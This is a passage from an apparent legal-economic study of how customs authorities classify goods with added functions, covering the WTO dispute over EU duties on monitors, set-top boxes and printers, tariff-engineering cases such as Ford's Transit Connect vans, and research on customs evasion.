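WTO rules forbid a government from charging higher duties than its schedule allows. The complainants therefore only had to prove that the EU's instructions would necessarily impose duties on at least some monitors with DVI sockets that were entitled to duty-free entry. This meant the panel could decide the case without assigning a tariff code to any particular model.

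Attachment B covers flat-panel display devices "for products falling within this agreement," such as computers. The EU read "for" as "only for," while the complainants read it as "also for." The WTO panel sided with the complainants. A display could also work with other equipment, as long as it was designed for use with a computer or another ITA product.

The description also contained no limit on screen size, resolution or type of socket. The negotiators had used generic terms that covered a wide range of technologies, and the panel refused to add limits they had left out. A government that wants to make a narrower promise can specify dimensions or technical features, and other governments can then decide whether to accept it. The invention of DVI after 1996 made no difference because the promise had never depended on the type of socket. In the panel's view, the negotiators had settled the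 case of the DVI monitor by choosing such general words, whereas Hart might have said that they left it open because they could not foresee it.

Conconi and Howse write that the panel told governments to interpret ITA commitments dynamically, in light of the pace of technology. That seems too strong. The panel said in a footnote that it did not need an "evolutionary interpretation," in which a term's meaning develops over time, because the ordinary meaning already covered these monitors. The panel also doubted the EU's account of the history. There was evidence that LCD screens had been on sale since 1988, and another entry in the ITA appeared to allow for monitors that take signals from several sources.

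Some screens would still fail to qualify, because the panel said that being able to receive a computer's signal was not enough. A display's resolution might be too low to show the signal well, for example. Yang complains that the panel required an "acceptable level of functionality or operability" without explaining what that was. The complaint is fair, especially for large screens. A sharp television with a computer socket could pass a test of picture quality, so its classification would depend on whether its maker had designed it for use with a computer.

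The EU had made a separate promise on subheading 8471.60, which covers the input and output units of computers. A legal note limits that subheading to units "of a kind solely or principally used" in a computer system. The EU argued that a monitor with several uses could also fit heading 8528, for video monitors, and would then belong there under GRI 3(c) because 8528 is the later heading. The panel accepted that this might be correct for some monitors, but objected that the EU had assumed it for all of them in its notes. The EU also relied on *Kamino*, a European Court of Justice judgment about monitors, but the panel remarked that the court's view was similar to its own.

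SCL's *Tariff Treatment and IT Products* (2010), a lawyer's summary of the case, quotes the panel's conclusion that even with the duty temporarily suspended, the EU was treating the monitors less favorably than it had promised.

### Set-top boxes that record

A set-top box converts a television signal from a cable, satellite or internet connection for display on a screen. Attachment B covers boxes "which have a communication function" and describes a device with a microprocessor, a modem for internet access and a way to exchange information interactively. It does not mention recording. The EU's explanatory note of May 2008 excluded any box with a hard disk or DVD drive that could record or play.

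The EU defended the note by arguing that "which have" restricted the category to a certain kind of box, and that recording could become so prominent that a device was really a video recorder. It gave the example of a box whose functions were 1 percent communication and 99 percent something else. The United States denied that anyone could divide a box into percentages like this. It also pointed out that in 2000 the EU had added a tariff line to its own schedule for boxes "with" a communication function, which made it hard to read much into the words "which have."

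The WTO panel held that a box with a communication function may have other functions too, and its definition of a set-top box included devices that record digital video. But it also held that the promise did not cover a device if additional features, or incorporation into a larger product, meant that it was no longer "in essence" a set-top box with a communication function. Officials had to judge this case by case, from the objective characteristics of the product as it arrived at the border.

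The EU described a similar test to the panel. It said it would treat recording and playback buttons, a remote control designed for recording, and software that downloaded television programs as signs that a box was a recorder. A keyboard for writing emails, or a disk that stored attachments, would suggest that it was not. This test is reasonable, but the EU's note did not contain it. Under the note, a hard disk for recording was enough to exclude a box, whatever else the box did.

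The dispute over modems was about how technically to read the word "modem". The EU said that a modem must convert signals between digital and analog form and connect directly to the internet. This would include telephone and cable modems but exclude Ethernet, Wi-Fi and ISDN, a digital telephone service. The EU pointed out that the United States had itself distinguished modems from local-network equipment in a 1990s dispute. The panel decided that the description was mainly about what the box could do, so any built-in technology that gave access to the internet and allowed two-way exchange could count as a modem. This part of the ruling covered existing technology as well as later inventions, because ISDN already existed when governments negotiated the ITA.

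### Printers that copy

The EU had agreed to charge no duty on computer input and output units under subheading 8471.60, and at most 6 percent on certain photocopiers under subheading 9009.12. It had to choose which commitment to apply to multifunction printers. The EU said that a machine belonged with the photocopiers if copying was at least as important as its other functions.

The photocopier subheading covered electrostatic machines that reproduce the original image onto the copy through an intermediate. In a traditional copier, a lamp lights the page, and lenses and mirrors project its image onto an electrically charged drum. The drum picks up powdered ink, called toner, in the pattern of the image and transfers it to paper. A digital machine scans the page and turns the image into data. A laser then redraws the image on a drum, and the machine can print any number of copies from a single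 scan.

The EU argued that both methods used light and a drum, so digital copying was a form of photocopying. The official notes on the 1996 subheading described lenses and mirrors, but the EU said this only reflected the technology of the day. The WTO panel disagreed. It concluded that the notes described a particular analog process, in which the optical system projects an image onto the drum, while a scanner's optics collect data. Some scanners have no lenses or mirrors.

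The two sides switched positions between monitors and copiers. On monitors, the EU said that the 1996 wording could not extend to later technology, and the complainants said that it could. On copiers, the EU argued that an old description covered a new method, and the complainants objected. The panel rejected the EU's argument both times, but its rulings were consistent because the two descriptions were different. "Flat panel display devices" is general enough to cover new technology, while the photocopier entry specified a process and so excluded machines that copied in another way.

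The panel therefore said that the machines could not fall under the photocopier subheading, whether copying was their primary function, a secondary one or equal to the rest. At least some of the machines qualified as input or output units of a computer, so the EU could not charge a 6 percent duty on all of them.

To qualify, a printer had to be "of a kind solely or principally used" with a computer. The EU read this as excluding machines that people mainly used for copying. The panel instead considered what the machine was designed and intended for, as shown by its physical characteristics. In a passage that Conconi and Howse quote, the panel said this seemed to be the European Court of Justice's position in *Kip*, a 2008 judgment on printers that copy. Under this test, an office does not change its printer's tariff category by using it mainly as a copier.

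A new edition of the HS had taken effect in 2007, with a single subheading for machines that combine two or more of printing, copying and faxing and can connect to a computer or network. This made such machines easier to classify, but the argument over duty continued. The EU divided the new subheading into codes of its own and charged a 6 percent duty on one of them, which it regarded as the successor to the old photocopier entry. The panel found that the EU was charging more than it had promised in 1996 on at least some of the machines, though it did not object to the classification.

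Copiers that could fax but could not connect to a computer raised the same issue in a simpler form. Everyone agreed that they fitted the duty-free subheading for fax machines, 8517.21. The EU said that they also fitted the photocopier subheading, 9009.12, that neither function gave them their essential character, and that GRI 3(c) therefore required the subheading that came later in numerical order, 9009.12. But the panel had ruled that digital copiers were not photocopiers in the relevant sense, so it did not need GRI 3(c) to choose between the two. The United States had suggested that some of these machines might instead belong in 8472.90, a residual entry for office machines. The panel noted in a footnote that, if the choice were between that entry and the fax subheading, GRI 3(c) would select the duty-free fax subheading because it comes later. The panel made no finding on 8472.90 because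 neither side had properly argued what it covered.

### Advice that breaches a promise

The EU also argued that some of the measures in dispute could not break its promises because they were only advice. It had excluded both set-top boxes with hard disks and monitors with DVI sockets through explanatory notes to the Combined Nomenclature, the EU's eight-digit version of the HS. The European Court of Justice had held that such notes are an important aid to interpretation but are not binding. National customs officers were supposed to apply the nomenclature itself and could depart from a note that contradicted it.

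The WTO panel replied that the notes' status in EU law did not settle the matter, and it considered how they worked in practice. The European Commission adopted the notes to make classification uniform, after discussing them with the customs authorities of all the member states. A member state that departed from a note risked a lawsuit from the Commission, and an advance ruling lapsed if it conflicted with a new note. National officials had also cited notes to justify their own rulings. The panel concluded that the notes gave general guidance for future cases and created expectations among traders, so a complainant could challenge them without waiting for a particular shipment. It also found a breach in a non-binding 2005 statement that guided customs officers to tax faster copiers.

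A related complaint was that the EU published the changes too late. An EU committee of customs officials voted for the exclusions for set-top boxes in October 2006 and April 2007, but the EU did not publish them in its official journal until May 2008. The United States and Taiwan submitted national rulings that had relied on the changes before they were published. The EU replied that the votes were a preparatory step with no legal effect, and that drafts and minutes had been available on a website. According to Conconi and Howse, the panel found for the complainants on this point too. They approve of the finding because a government could otherwise escape its duty to publish rules by making them informally. Their reasoning seems sound, since an importer pays the same 13.9 percent duty whether the customs officer is following a regulation or advice.

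### What Conconi and Howse would change

Conconi, an economist, and Howse, a law professor, welcome the result. The duties raised prices for European consumers and probably reduced their choice. They think the uncertainty also did harm, because a company will invest less in a new feature if its product may lose duty-free entry as a result. They mostly criticize the EU, but they also find fault with the panel's reasoning.

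The ITA's preamble speaks of "maximum freedom of world trade in information technology products" and of encouraging technological development. The panel gave these statements no specific weight because they expressed wishes and imposed no obligations. Conconi and Howse call this extraordinary, because a preamble may be the best evidence of an agreement's purpose. They have a point, but the preamble would not have made the boundary much clearer. Maximum freedom of trade is as good an argument for including televisions as for including monitors, and the negotiators had deliberately left televisions out.

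Conconi and Howse also question how little room the panel left for national judgment. The words "of a kind" had no official definition, and the secretariat of the World Customs Organization told the panel it seemed reasonable to conclude that each customs administration could interpret them case by case. The panel chose to determine the correct reading itself. Conconi and Howse see advantages in asking only whether the EU's reading was objective and reasonable, which would avoid preempting a later decision by the customs organization.

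The WTO's Appellate Body had already faced a harder problem, a product that seemed to fit two headings, in a case about chicken that was both frozen and salted. The complainants won by showing that the meat could fall under the heading with the lower duty. On that approach, a government may have to charge the lower rate whenever two headings fit. Traders would gain certainty, but Conconi and Howse warn that some manufacturers would make their products ambiguous on purpose. They think the printer ruling was an improvement because the panel also examined the rival heading and found that it did not apply.

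The panel said repeatedly that only some of the products in dispute were covered, and it left officials to decide the rest individually. Conconi and Howse therefore overstate the ruling's reach when they say it effectively extended duty-free entry to all newly developed products that combine features from inside and outside the ITA.

### When an added function changes the category

The set-top box ruling comes closest to the view that an added function leaves a product's category unchanged until that function dominates. Under the ruling, a box stays in its category while it is still essentially a box for communicating, and presumably leaves it when recording becomes the main function. The panel did not say how to measure that change, and the EU's example of a box with 1 percent communication is too extreme to help with the ordinary case of a household that uses its box for both communicating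 and recording.

The printers do not fit the hypothesis. Even if copying had been their main function, the old entry for photocopiers would not have covered them, because it described a different process. An official therefore has to ask whether the rival category describes the product at all before comparing functions. For the monitors, the answer also depended on which promise was in question. Subheading 8471.60 required a monitor to be of a kind used solely or principally with a computer, which involves comparing functions. Attachment B required only that it be designed for use with a computer and work acceptably with one.

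An added function does not always have to dominate to change a product's classification. Under GRI 3(c), a new function that is only as important as the old one can move the product, but only if the new function's heading has the higher number. The EU made this argument about monitors and fax machines, and the Commission's reasoning about the smartwatch in 2024 had the same structure.

It can also be hard to decide whether any one function dominates, as in the Fitbit rulings. Communication had become central to how the trackers worked, but it was not the main reason people bought them.

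A more accurate rule would be that an added function moves a product only if another category's description covers the resulting product and the new function either outweighs the original one or prevails under the tie-breaking rule. Even then, the duty may not change, because a product described in Attachment B is entitled to duty-free entry under any heading.

Such a test takes a lot of work to apply. An officer can see a DVI socket or look up a copying speed in seconds, but has to study a set-top box's design to decide what it is in essence. In Kaplow's terms, the panel made the EU replace rules with a standard that is harder to apply, because the rules taxed products that the EU had promised to exempt. The EU did not appeal, and the European Commission's *WT/DS377* gives June 30, 2011 as its deadline for complying. Five days before the deadline, the EU published a regulation that freed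 many of the products from duty. But it introduced a duty of 2.2 percent on machines whose principal function was digital copying, and the EU's customs committee proposed to identify them by their copying speed. The three complainants objected that these measures did not comply with the ruling. Conconi and Howse expected further litigation, because the wording was so ambiguous that the same machine might enter free at one European port and owe duty at another.

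## Can a maker choose its category by changing the design or the description?

A printer manufacturer can try to avoid a duty that depends on copying speed by building a slower copier or by describing the same machine differently. Customs law generally allows the change in design and gives the change in description little weight on its own. Design and description are harder to separate when a tariff heading depends on what a product is designed for, because the maker's brochures and plans then become evidence about the design. Ford lost a long dispute over delivery vans for this reason.

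### Name, physical features and use

Customs officials can judge what a product is from the name people give it, its physical features and the way people use it. How much each one matters depends on the wording of the tariff heading. US courts distinguish two types of heading, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit explained in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019). An *eo nomine* heading (Latin for "by name") describes goods by a specific name, and it normally covers every form of the named article, including improved forms. A use heading describes goods by how people use them.

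Most disputes about use concern principal use. Customs officers look at how people in the United States use goods of the same class or kind around the date of importation, and classify the goods by the use that exceeds any other single use, so one buyer's unusual use doesn't matter. A few headings depend on actual use instead. For these, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2017), the importer must intend the stated use at the time of importation, put the goods to that use, and prove it within three years. An importer can therefore choose its category under an actual-use heading, but only if the goods are used as it stated.

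Under the principal-use rule, officers must first work out which class of goods the import belongs to, meaning the goods that buyers treat as interchangeable with it. An American customs appeals court listed seven factors for this purpose in *United States v. Carborundum Co.* (1976):

- the general physical characteristics of the goods
- whether people use them in the same way as the goods that define the class
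- whether it makes economic sense to use them that way
- what the final purchasers expect
- the channels of trade through which the goods move
- the setting in which they are sold, including accessories, advertising and display
- whether the trade recognizes the use

The seven factors have no fixed weights. The maker's own statements count through its advertising, but mainly under one factor. Buyers and dealers supply much of the other evidence, which may contradict the advertising.

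The name of a tariff heading can also imply a use. US tariff law has a heading for "other wood screws," which covers metal screws for fastening wood, and the appeals court held that applying it requires considering what a screw is meant for. The court later decided that the names "pliers" and "wrenches" do not imply a use.

EU law is stricter about intentions. The European Court of Justice classifies goods by their objective characteristics and properties. Under a rule it stated in *Thyssen Haniel Logistic* (1995), intended use counts only if it is inherent in the product and officials can assess it from those characteristics. The recording buttons that the EU mentioned in the set-top box dispute meet this test, because an officer can find them on the product. A brochure can at most help to explain the box's characteristics, because it is not one itself. This lets officers at different ports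 examine the same features and reach the same answer without asking what the manufacturer intended. But the rule doesn't settle how to classify a product that physically suits two uses equally well, so the officer has to use a tie-breaker.

US courts sometimes take almost the same position. In *Western States Import Co. v. United States* (1998), an importer argued that its bicycles fit a tariff entry for bicycles "not designed for use with" wide tires because it shipped them with narrow ones. The Federal Circuit ruled that the entry covered only bicycles whose design made them unsuitable for wider tires, and it declined to give priority to the designer's intent. Neither legal system relies on the maker's account as heavily as the AI Act, which defines an AI system's intended purpose by what the provider says about it.

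### Are the X-Men human?

A company's interests at customs can conflict with the way it sells its products. In 1994, Toy Biz imported action figures of Marvel Comics characters from China. The US tariff was 12 percent on "dolls representing only human beings" and 6.8 percent on toys representing animals or non-human creatures. Customs classified the figures as dolls because they had human faces, limbs and clothing. Toy Biz sued, arguing that the characters were not human.

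Judge Judith Barzilay agreed in the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2003). She reasoned that a toy must do more than resemble a human being to represent one. The official notes to the tariff classified angels, robots and devils as non-human toys even if their bodies were mostly human, so counting human features could not decide the classification. Most of the X-Men figures had at least one non-human feature, such as Wolverine's claws, and the characters were known in popular culture as mutants. Law and the Multiverse's *Are the X-Men Human?* (2011) notes that the decision also covered Spider-Man, the Fantastic Four and their villains.

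Barzilay's third reason was that the packaging presented the figures as mutants, or as people born with "x-tra power." This supported Toy Biz's case that the characters were more than human, but the company had also marketed them as human. The packaging called them people, and one box described mutants living alongside "normal humans," which suggests that a mutant might be an unusual human.

The classification of one figure, Longshot, depended almost entirely on its description. The figure looked like a young man with long blond hair and throwing knives, and his body had no visibly inhuman features, but the packaging described his extraordinary agility and luck. Barzilay added in a footnote that a manufacturer could not escape the doll category simply by labeling a toy non-human. The label was persuasive here because anyone who knew the comics would have agreed with it. The need for such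 outside support is also relevant to AI providers' disclaimers.

Adding a non-human feature did not always change a toy's category either. Customs had earlier examined a figure called Gloriana, whose only non-human feature was a set of small wings attached to the cloth on its back. The wings were hard to recognize and came off without damaging the toy, so Customs classified the figure as a doll.

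### Darkened sugar

Tariff engineering is the practice of designing or altering a product so that it lawfully falls into a category with a lower duty. The U.S. Supreme Court has allowed it since 1881, when it decided *Merritt v. Welsh*, a case about a tariff that taxed sugar by its color. The duty was 1.75 cents a pound on the darkest grade and 3.25 cents on the lightest listed grade, plus a surcharge of a quarter of the duty. Officers compared each shipment with sugar samples in sealed glass bottles from Holland, numbered from dark to nearly white.

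Color had been a fair guide to quality when producers boiled cane juice in open pans. By the 1870s, they were using vacuum pans and centrifuges and could make sugar that was dark but very pure. In 1879, the Treasury told its officers to measure the sugar content with an optical instrument and move purer sugars into a higher grade. The importers S. & W. Welsh, whose sugar was dark enough for the lowest rate, had to pay one of the next two higher rates. The government offered to prove that the manufacturer had darkened the sugar on purpose by adding molasses during production.

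The Supreme Court held that this would make no difference. Congress had chosen color as the test, perhaps mistakenly believing that it would always indicate quality, and only Congress could change the test. Manufacturers could make their goods as they pleased, even to avoid a duty, "so long as no deception is practised." In Schauer's terms, color was a generalization that stood in for quality, and the Court enforced it after color had stopped indicating quality.

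Two justices dissented. The majority had suggested that coloring the sugar after manufacture might be fraud, and Justice Stanley Matthews could not see why the same coloring was lawful if done a little earlier. If the color of the imported sugar was the only test, he wrote, officers had no reason to ask when the color was added. His objection exposes an inconsistency, because the majority wanted officers to look only at the sugar as imported, but its exception for fraud depended on when the sugar was colored.

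Later courts built on *Merritt* and on the related principle that customs officers classify goods by their condition on arrival. In its 2017 Ford decision, the U.S. Court of International Trade reviewed how judges had applied both principles to importers who were plainly trying to save money.

| Case | What the importer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Falk v. Robertson* (1890) | Hid fine tobacco in bales of poor tobacco | Fraud |
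| *Seeberger v. Farwell* (1891) | Brought in wool garments with 6 percent cotton to avoid the duty on pure wool | Lower duty |
| *United States v. Schoverling* (1892) | Imported gunstocks while another importer brought in the barrels | Not complete guns |
| *United States v. Irwin* (1897) | Shipped stocks and barrels together but declared them as parts | Complete guns |
| *United States v. Citroen* (1912) | Imported loose pearls that had been a necklace and would be one again | Not strung pearls |

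*Citroen* also stated the limit, which is that an importer cannot escape a duty by "disguise or artifice." The tobacco case is easy because the importer concealed what was in the bale. It is harder to say whether a real, visible feature is an artifice if the importer intends to remove it as soon as the goods clear customs.

### Molasses that went back to Canada

Heartland By-Products, a sugar refiner in Michigan, brought that problem to court. US law limited how much sugar could enter at a low duty, but the limit did not apply to syrups in which more than 6 percent of the dissolved solids were something other than sugar. The statute excluded "any foreign substances" from that percentage. In 1995, Heartland asked for an advance ruling on a Canadian syrup made from raw sugar, molasses and water, and Customs ruled that the limit did not apply to it. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for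 the Federal Circuit's decision in *Heartland By-Products v. U.S.* (2001), the company set up its business in reliance on the ruling and began refining in mid-1997.

Heartland removed the molasses in Michigan, sold the liquid sugar to food manufacturers, and sent most of the molasses back to Canada, where its sister company mixed it into the next batch. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* says that Heartland had not mentioned this part of the plan when it asked for the ruling. According to a later U.S. Court of International Trade opinion in the dispute, the duty was 0.35 cents a liter for syrup not subject to the limit and 35.74 cents a kilogram for sugar imported above it.

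American sugar producers complained in January 1998, and Customs revoked the ruling the following year. The trade court sided with Heartland, reasoning that motive is irrelevant and that an importer may stop production at whatever point suits it for duty purposes. The Federal Circuit reversed in August 2001.

Heartland is a weaker precedent against temporary features than it looks, because the majority ruled on a narrower ground. It accepted Customs' view that the added molasses was a "foreign substance," which officers had to exclude when they measured the solids. Only Judge Daniel Friedman, in a separate opinion, called the scheme an artifice, noting that adding the molasses and taking it out again served no manufacturing or commercial purpose. So it was still unsettled whether tariff engineering extends to features that the importer will remove when Ford began shipping vans from Turkey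 in 2009.

### Ford's back seats

The United States charges a 25 percent duty on imported cargo vans and 2.5 percent on imported passenger vehicles. The higher rate, which importers still call the chicken tax, dates from the 1960s, when Europe raised its duty on American chicken and the United States retaliated with a duty on trucks.

Ford made its Transit Connect as a wagon and a van at a factory in Kocaeli. Wagon buyers received the vehicle with its five seats. Van buyers ordered and received a two-seat cargo vehicle, but Ford shipped it with a second row of seats and declared it as a passenger vehicle. After each van cleared customs, and before it left the port, a contractor removed the second row and its seat belts, fixed a steel panel over the footwell and laid a cargo mat. On some vans, the contractor also replaced the side windows with solid panels. The seats were recycled or scrapped.

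On a van with a hypothetical customs value of $20,000, Ford would owe $500 at 2.5 percent and $5,000 at 25 percent. It would come out ahead if it could buy, ship, remove and dispose of a back seat for less than $4,500. In general, a temporary feature saves money if it costs less than V × (h − l), where V is the value of the goods and h and l are the higher and lower rates. Ford's buyers never saw the seats, but a permanent feature also has to be acceptable to buyers, who may not want cotton in their wool, for example.

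Ford made the seats cheaper because no one would sit in them. The first vans had a seat like the wagon's, built for about 150,000 miles of use. In the 2010 model year, Ford removed the headrests and the mechanism that locked the seat out of the way when it was folded forward. It then removed four of the seven wires that supported the backrest, switched to a cheaper fabric, and stopped painting the exposed metal. An engineer at the factory wrote to a colleague in March 2010 that the seats "will be scrapped in US," but should still meet the legal requirements. Ford had considered sending them back to Turkey for reuse, but Turkish customs law did not allow it.

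Between March 2010 and November 2012, Customs finalized without objection 477 entries of Transit Connects that Ford had declared as passenger vehicles. It had not reviewed 446 of them, and no import specialist had physically inspected the vehicles in the other 31. In the winter of 2011–12, a supervisor in Baltimore discovered the practice while training a colleague, after noticing that the passenger and cargo versions seemed to differ only in the back seat. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *HQ H220856* (2013) then classified the vans as goods vehicles, and Ford went to court over a single shipment from December 2011.

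### Two courts and one van

The passenger heading, 8703, covers vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons." Both courts applied *Marubeni America Corp. v. United States*, a 1994 decision on the Nissan Pathfinder. It held that a vehicle belongs in this heading if the purpose of carrying people outweighs that of carrying goods. Judges must consider both the vehicle's structure, such as the chassis and suspension, and its secondary features, such as seats and footwells.

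Judge Mark Barnett of the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled for Ford in August 2017. The van arrived with the chassis of the Ford Focus passenger car, rear doors with windows, child locks, and a second row with seat belts and anchors for a child seat. Barnett found that the second-row seat, though cheap and perhaps ugly, was "still a seat." Ford's plan to remove it was immaterial, because the Supreme Court had long held that a wish to avoid duty did not affect classification. He also found that the seat was not a disguise, because Ford had concealed nothing, while the importers in earlier disguise cases had concealed what their goods were. Barnett also thought that customs officers would apply the law unevenly if they had to decide which manufacturing steps were genuine.

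The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed Barnett in June 2019. It said that heading 8703 was an *eo nomine* provision, but that the words "principally designed for" referred to an intention, so he should have considered how Ford meant people to use the van. The court agreed that much of the van's structure pointed toward passenger use, but found that the secondary features did not, because Ford had designed what the court called "sham rear seats" to be removed.

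The court then applied several of the *Carborundum* factors, and Ford's own statements were strong evidence against the company. Its brochures advertised up to 129.6 cubic feet of cargo space behind the front seats and offered no second row in the van. Its market research had found that the vehicle had "little appeal" for personal use. Before anyone ordered the vans in the shipment, Ford had signed a contract to have every second-row seat removed. The court classified the vans under heading 8704, for goods vehicles, at a duty of 25 percent.

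Ford would have lost even if the two purposes had been equal. As the U.S. government's *Government Response* to Ford's request for a rehearing pointed out, a vehicle equally capable of carrying people and goods goes into the goods heading. The passenger heading covers only vehicles "principally" designed to carry people, so an officer doesn't need the General Rules to choose between the two headings.

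Part of the appeals court's reasoning is weak. It counted the lack of rear vents, handholds and side airbags against the van, but Barnett had noted that the five-seat wagon lacked them too, and Customs had accepted the wagon as a passenger vehicle. The seat and Ford's plans for it were better evidence. Some of that evidence would probably have counted even under the European test, since an officer can see missing headrests and a bare metal floor. But an officer can't see the contract with the port company by inspecting the van. If that contract is relevant, importers can owe different duties on two physically identical vans because the makers have different plans. That seems hard to reconcile with judging goods in the condition in which they arrive.

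The court answered that the heading itself makes design part of the test, and that it had considered what Ford planned before importation rather than what happened afterward. This is a fair reading of the words, and it explains how *Merritt* and *Ford* can both be right. The sugar tariff depended on color, so the importer could satisfy it by making the sugar that color for any reason. Under the vehicle tariff, what mattered was the van's purpose, and a seat that nobody would use was poor evidence that the van was for passengers. A maker can therefore engineer its way into a category more easily when the test is physical than when it concerns purpose.

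Lawyers disagreed about how much the decision changed the law. *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019), a post on the Customs Law blog, said that the law on tariff engineering had not changed. That seems right as doctrine, because the court expressly declined to decide whether the seats were a disguise or artifice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers told the court that it had upended settled principles and made duties uncertain. Their worry is reasonable for importers whose headings contain words like "designed for," since a customs officer may now want to see their marketing plans. In October 2019, the Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case. The Supreme Court declined to take it in June 2020, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*.

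The government then sought civil penalties from Ford, which agreed in 2024 to pay $365 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*. The government alleged that Ford had misclassified vans from April 2009 to March 2013 and, separately, that it had undervalued some vehicles. The department did not say how much of the settlement related to each allegation, and the settlement included no finding that Ford was liable. A judge had once called Ford's treatment of the vans legitimate tariff engineering, so a company that relies on a favorable reading of an uncertain boundary can still end up paying a large sum.

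### What the trade statistics show

Court cases cannot show how common such behavior is. The Canadian estimate that a fifth of imports were misclassified does not help much either, because it does not separate deliberate errors from careless ones. Careless mistakes should raise an importer's duty about as often as they lower it, so economists have instead looked for errors that correlate with the tax rate.

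Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei did this in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004). Goods that travel from Hong Kong to China pass two customs services. Hong Kong records them as exports and China as imports, but only the Chinese record determines how much tax the importer owes. Fisman and Wei compared the two records for 1998, product by product, at the six-digit level of the HS. For each product they calculated an "evasion gap," the logarithm of reported exports minus the logarithm of reported imports, and estimated how it varied with China's tax on the product:

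ln(exports) − ln(imports) = a + b × tax rate + error

The tax rate included both the tariff and value-added tax. The two records will differ for innocent reasons, such as shipping costs and delays, but these should not produce a positive b unless they happen to be larger for heavily taxed goods. Fisman and Wei found that b was about 3, so a tax rate one percentage point higher was associated with a ratio of reported exports to reported imports about 3 percent higher. For a tax rate ten points higher, the estimate implies a ratio about 35 percent higher.

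An importer can create such a gap by understating the value of the goods or by declaring them as something else. To distinguish the two, Fisman and Wei added the average tax on closely related products to their analysis. That tax should matter only to importers who relabel goods. Holding a product's own tax constant, they found that more of its imports went missing when similar products were taxed less. The pattern was stronger for quantities than for values, as one would expect if importers were declaring whole shipments under a different code.

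Later studies also found that evasion rose with tariffs in other countries. In *Tariffs, Enforcement, and Customs Evasion* (2008), Prachi Mishra, Arvind Subramanian and Petia Topalova followed products as India made large tariff cuts in the 1990s. Tracking the same products at different rates answers one doubt about the Chinese result, that heavily taxed products might simply be harder to count. In *Differentiated Products and Evasion of Import Tariffs* (2008), Beata Javorcik and Gaia Narciso studied German exports to ten Eastern European countries. The gap responded more strongly to tariffs for products that vary by brand and quality than for standardized commodities, but they traced the difference mainly to false prices. Relabeling may therefore be a smaller part of evasion in some countries than it was in the trade between Hong Kong and China.

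These figures imperfectly measure how often makers choose their categories. They leave out successful tariff engineering, because a product that has really changed should appear under its new code in both countries' records. They may also include some honest disagreement. When a product plausibly fits two headings, the importer has a reason to declare the one with the lower tax, while the exporter, who owes nothing either way, may just as easily pick the other.

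## How long does it take to settle or repair a bad fit?

When a product plausibly fits two headings, the importer can ask customs to choose one before the goods arrive, and often gets an answer within a few months. Getting several countries to agree on the answer takes longer. Adding a separate entry for the product to the tariff list can take more than a decade.

### Advance rulings

Any importer or other interested person can ask U.S. Customs and Border Protection for a binding ruling. Routine questions go to specialists in New York, who aim to answer within 30 days and usually take 30 to 60, according to a guide by Tandom, a customs technology company. Harder questions go to headquarters, which took about seven months to rule on the Apple Watch. The agency expects 3,990 requests and appeals a year, including 262 requests to headquarters, according to its *Administrative Rulings* (2025).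 These figures include questions about a product's origin or value as well as its classification.

A ruling binds the agency only for the transaction it describes, but other importers can cite it as persuasive precedent. They can find it in a public database, the *CBP Customs Rulings Online Search System (CROSS)*, which links each ruling to any later rulings that modify or revoke it. Base's *CBP Rulings Search*, a separate website that draws on CROSS, covers more than 220,000 decisions.

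The EU's equivalent is a Binding Tariff Information (BTI) decision. A national customs authority issues it free of charge, and it binds both the holder and customs officers throughout the EU, according to Finnish Customs. The authority has 120 days to decide, or longer in exceptional cases (European Commission, 2019), and the decision is generally valid for three years. Member states issue about 40,000 to 45,000 decisions a year, more than ten times the American number, according to the European Commission's *Release of revised guidelines for the Binding Tariff Information process* (2025). The public database of decisions gets almost 50 million visits a year.

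Because one country's decision binds all the others, a company has a reason to seek the country that will give it the most favorable answer. The Commission calls this "BTI shopping" and has guidelines for customs authorities on how to prevent it.

### When customs authorities disagree

EU customs authorities that disagree about a product have 90 days to settle the matter before they must refer it to the Commission. If the Commission finds that their decisions conflict, it suspends new BTI decisions for those goods. An importer who applies during the suspension has to wait for a ruling.

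The Commission can end the dispute with a binding classification regulation, like the one on smartwatches. It first discusses the product with national experts in the Customs Code Committee. In March 2026, the committee's agenda included a virtual reality set, an interactive electronic toy and an aluminum vacuum cleaner hose, according to EY's *Customs Code Committee Summary Reports*. Two years after the Commission issued its smartwatch regulation, the committee also discussed changing the explanatory note on subheading 8517 62 00, which covers the communication devices at the center of the smartwatch dispute.

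Disputes between countries go to the WCO's Harmonized System Committee, which normally meets every March and September. Governments bring the cases, so a company has to persuade one of them to take up its product. The committee decides by simple majority, and the EU and its member states share one vote. The decision stands unless a government asks for a re-examination by the end of the second month after the session closes, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). A single government can therefore delay a decision, probably until at least the next session.

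Over the five sessions from September 2023 to September 2025, the Commission counted 85 classification opinions and 154 other classification decisions or pieces of guidance, or about 48 a session. The World Customs Organization (WCO) reports higher figures. For the March 2025 session, its *HSC Provisionally Adopts the Recommendation for HS 2028 Amendments at 75th Session* gives 66 classification decisions and 14 new opinions, while the Commission counted 41 and 13. For September 2025, the WCO's *Harmonized System Committee Concludes its 76th Session with Remarkable Outcomes* (2025) gives 40 and 21. The two bodies evidently count differently, but on either count the Harmonized System Committee decides fewer than 150 cases a year for the whole world, excluding long lists of pharmaceutical ingredients.

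The committee has little time for each case. Its members should in principle receive the working papers 30 days before a session, but 41 of the 85 documents for March 2025 arrived late. The papers often contain technical details that a government needs to decide how to vote.

Governments also do not always follow the committee's decisions. The World Customs Organization's *Classification Decisions* page links to a list of decisions that members cannot apply, for example because they would first have to change their legislation. In the EU, however, once the Commission publishes a notice of a committee decision, national authorities must revoke any conflicting BTI decision, even if its three years have not run out.

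### Waiting for a court

An importer can also take customs to court, usually after paying the duty or losing a protest. Measured from importation, the dispute over Nix's tomatoes lasted seven years, Toy Biz's over the X-Men about nine, and Ford's over its vans about eight and a half. The WTO dispute over the EU's duties on monitors and printers was quicker, taking about two years from the complaint to the panel's report, but only governments can bring WTO cases.

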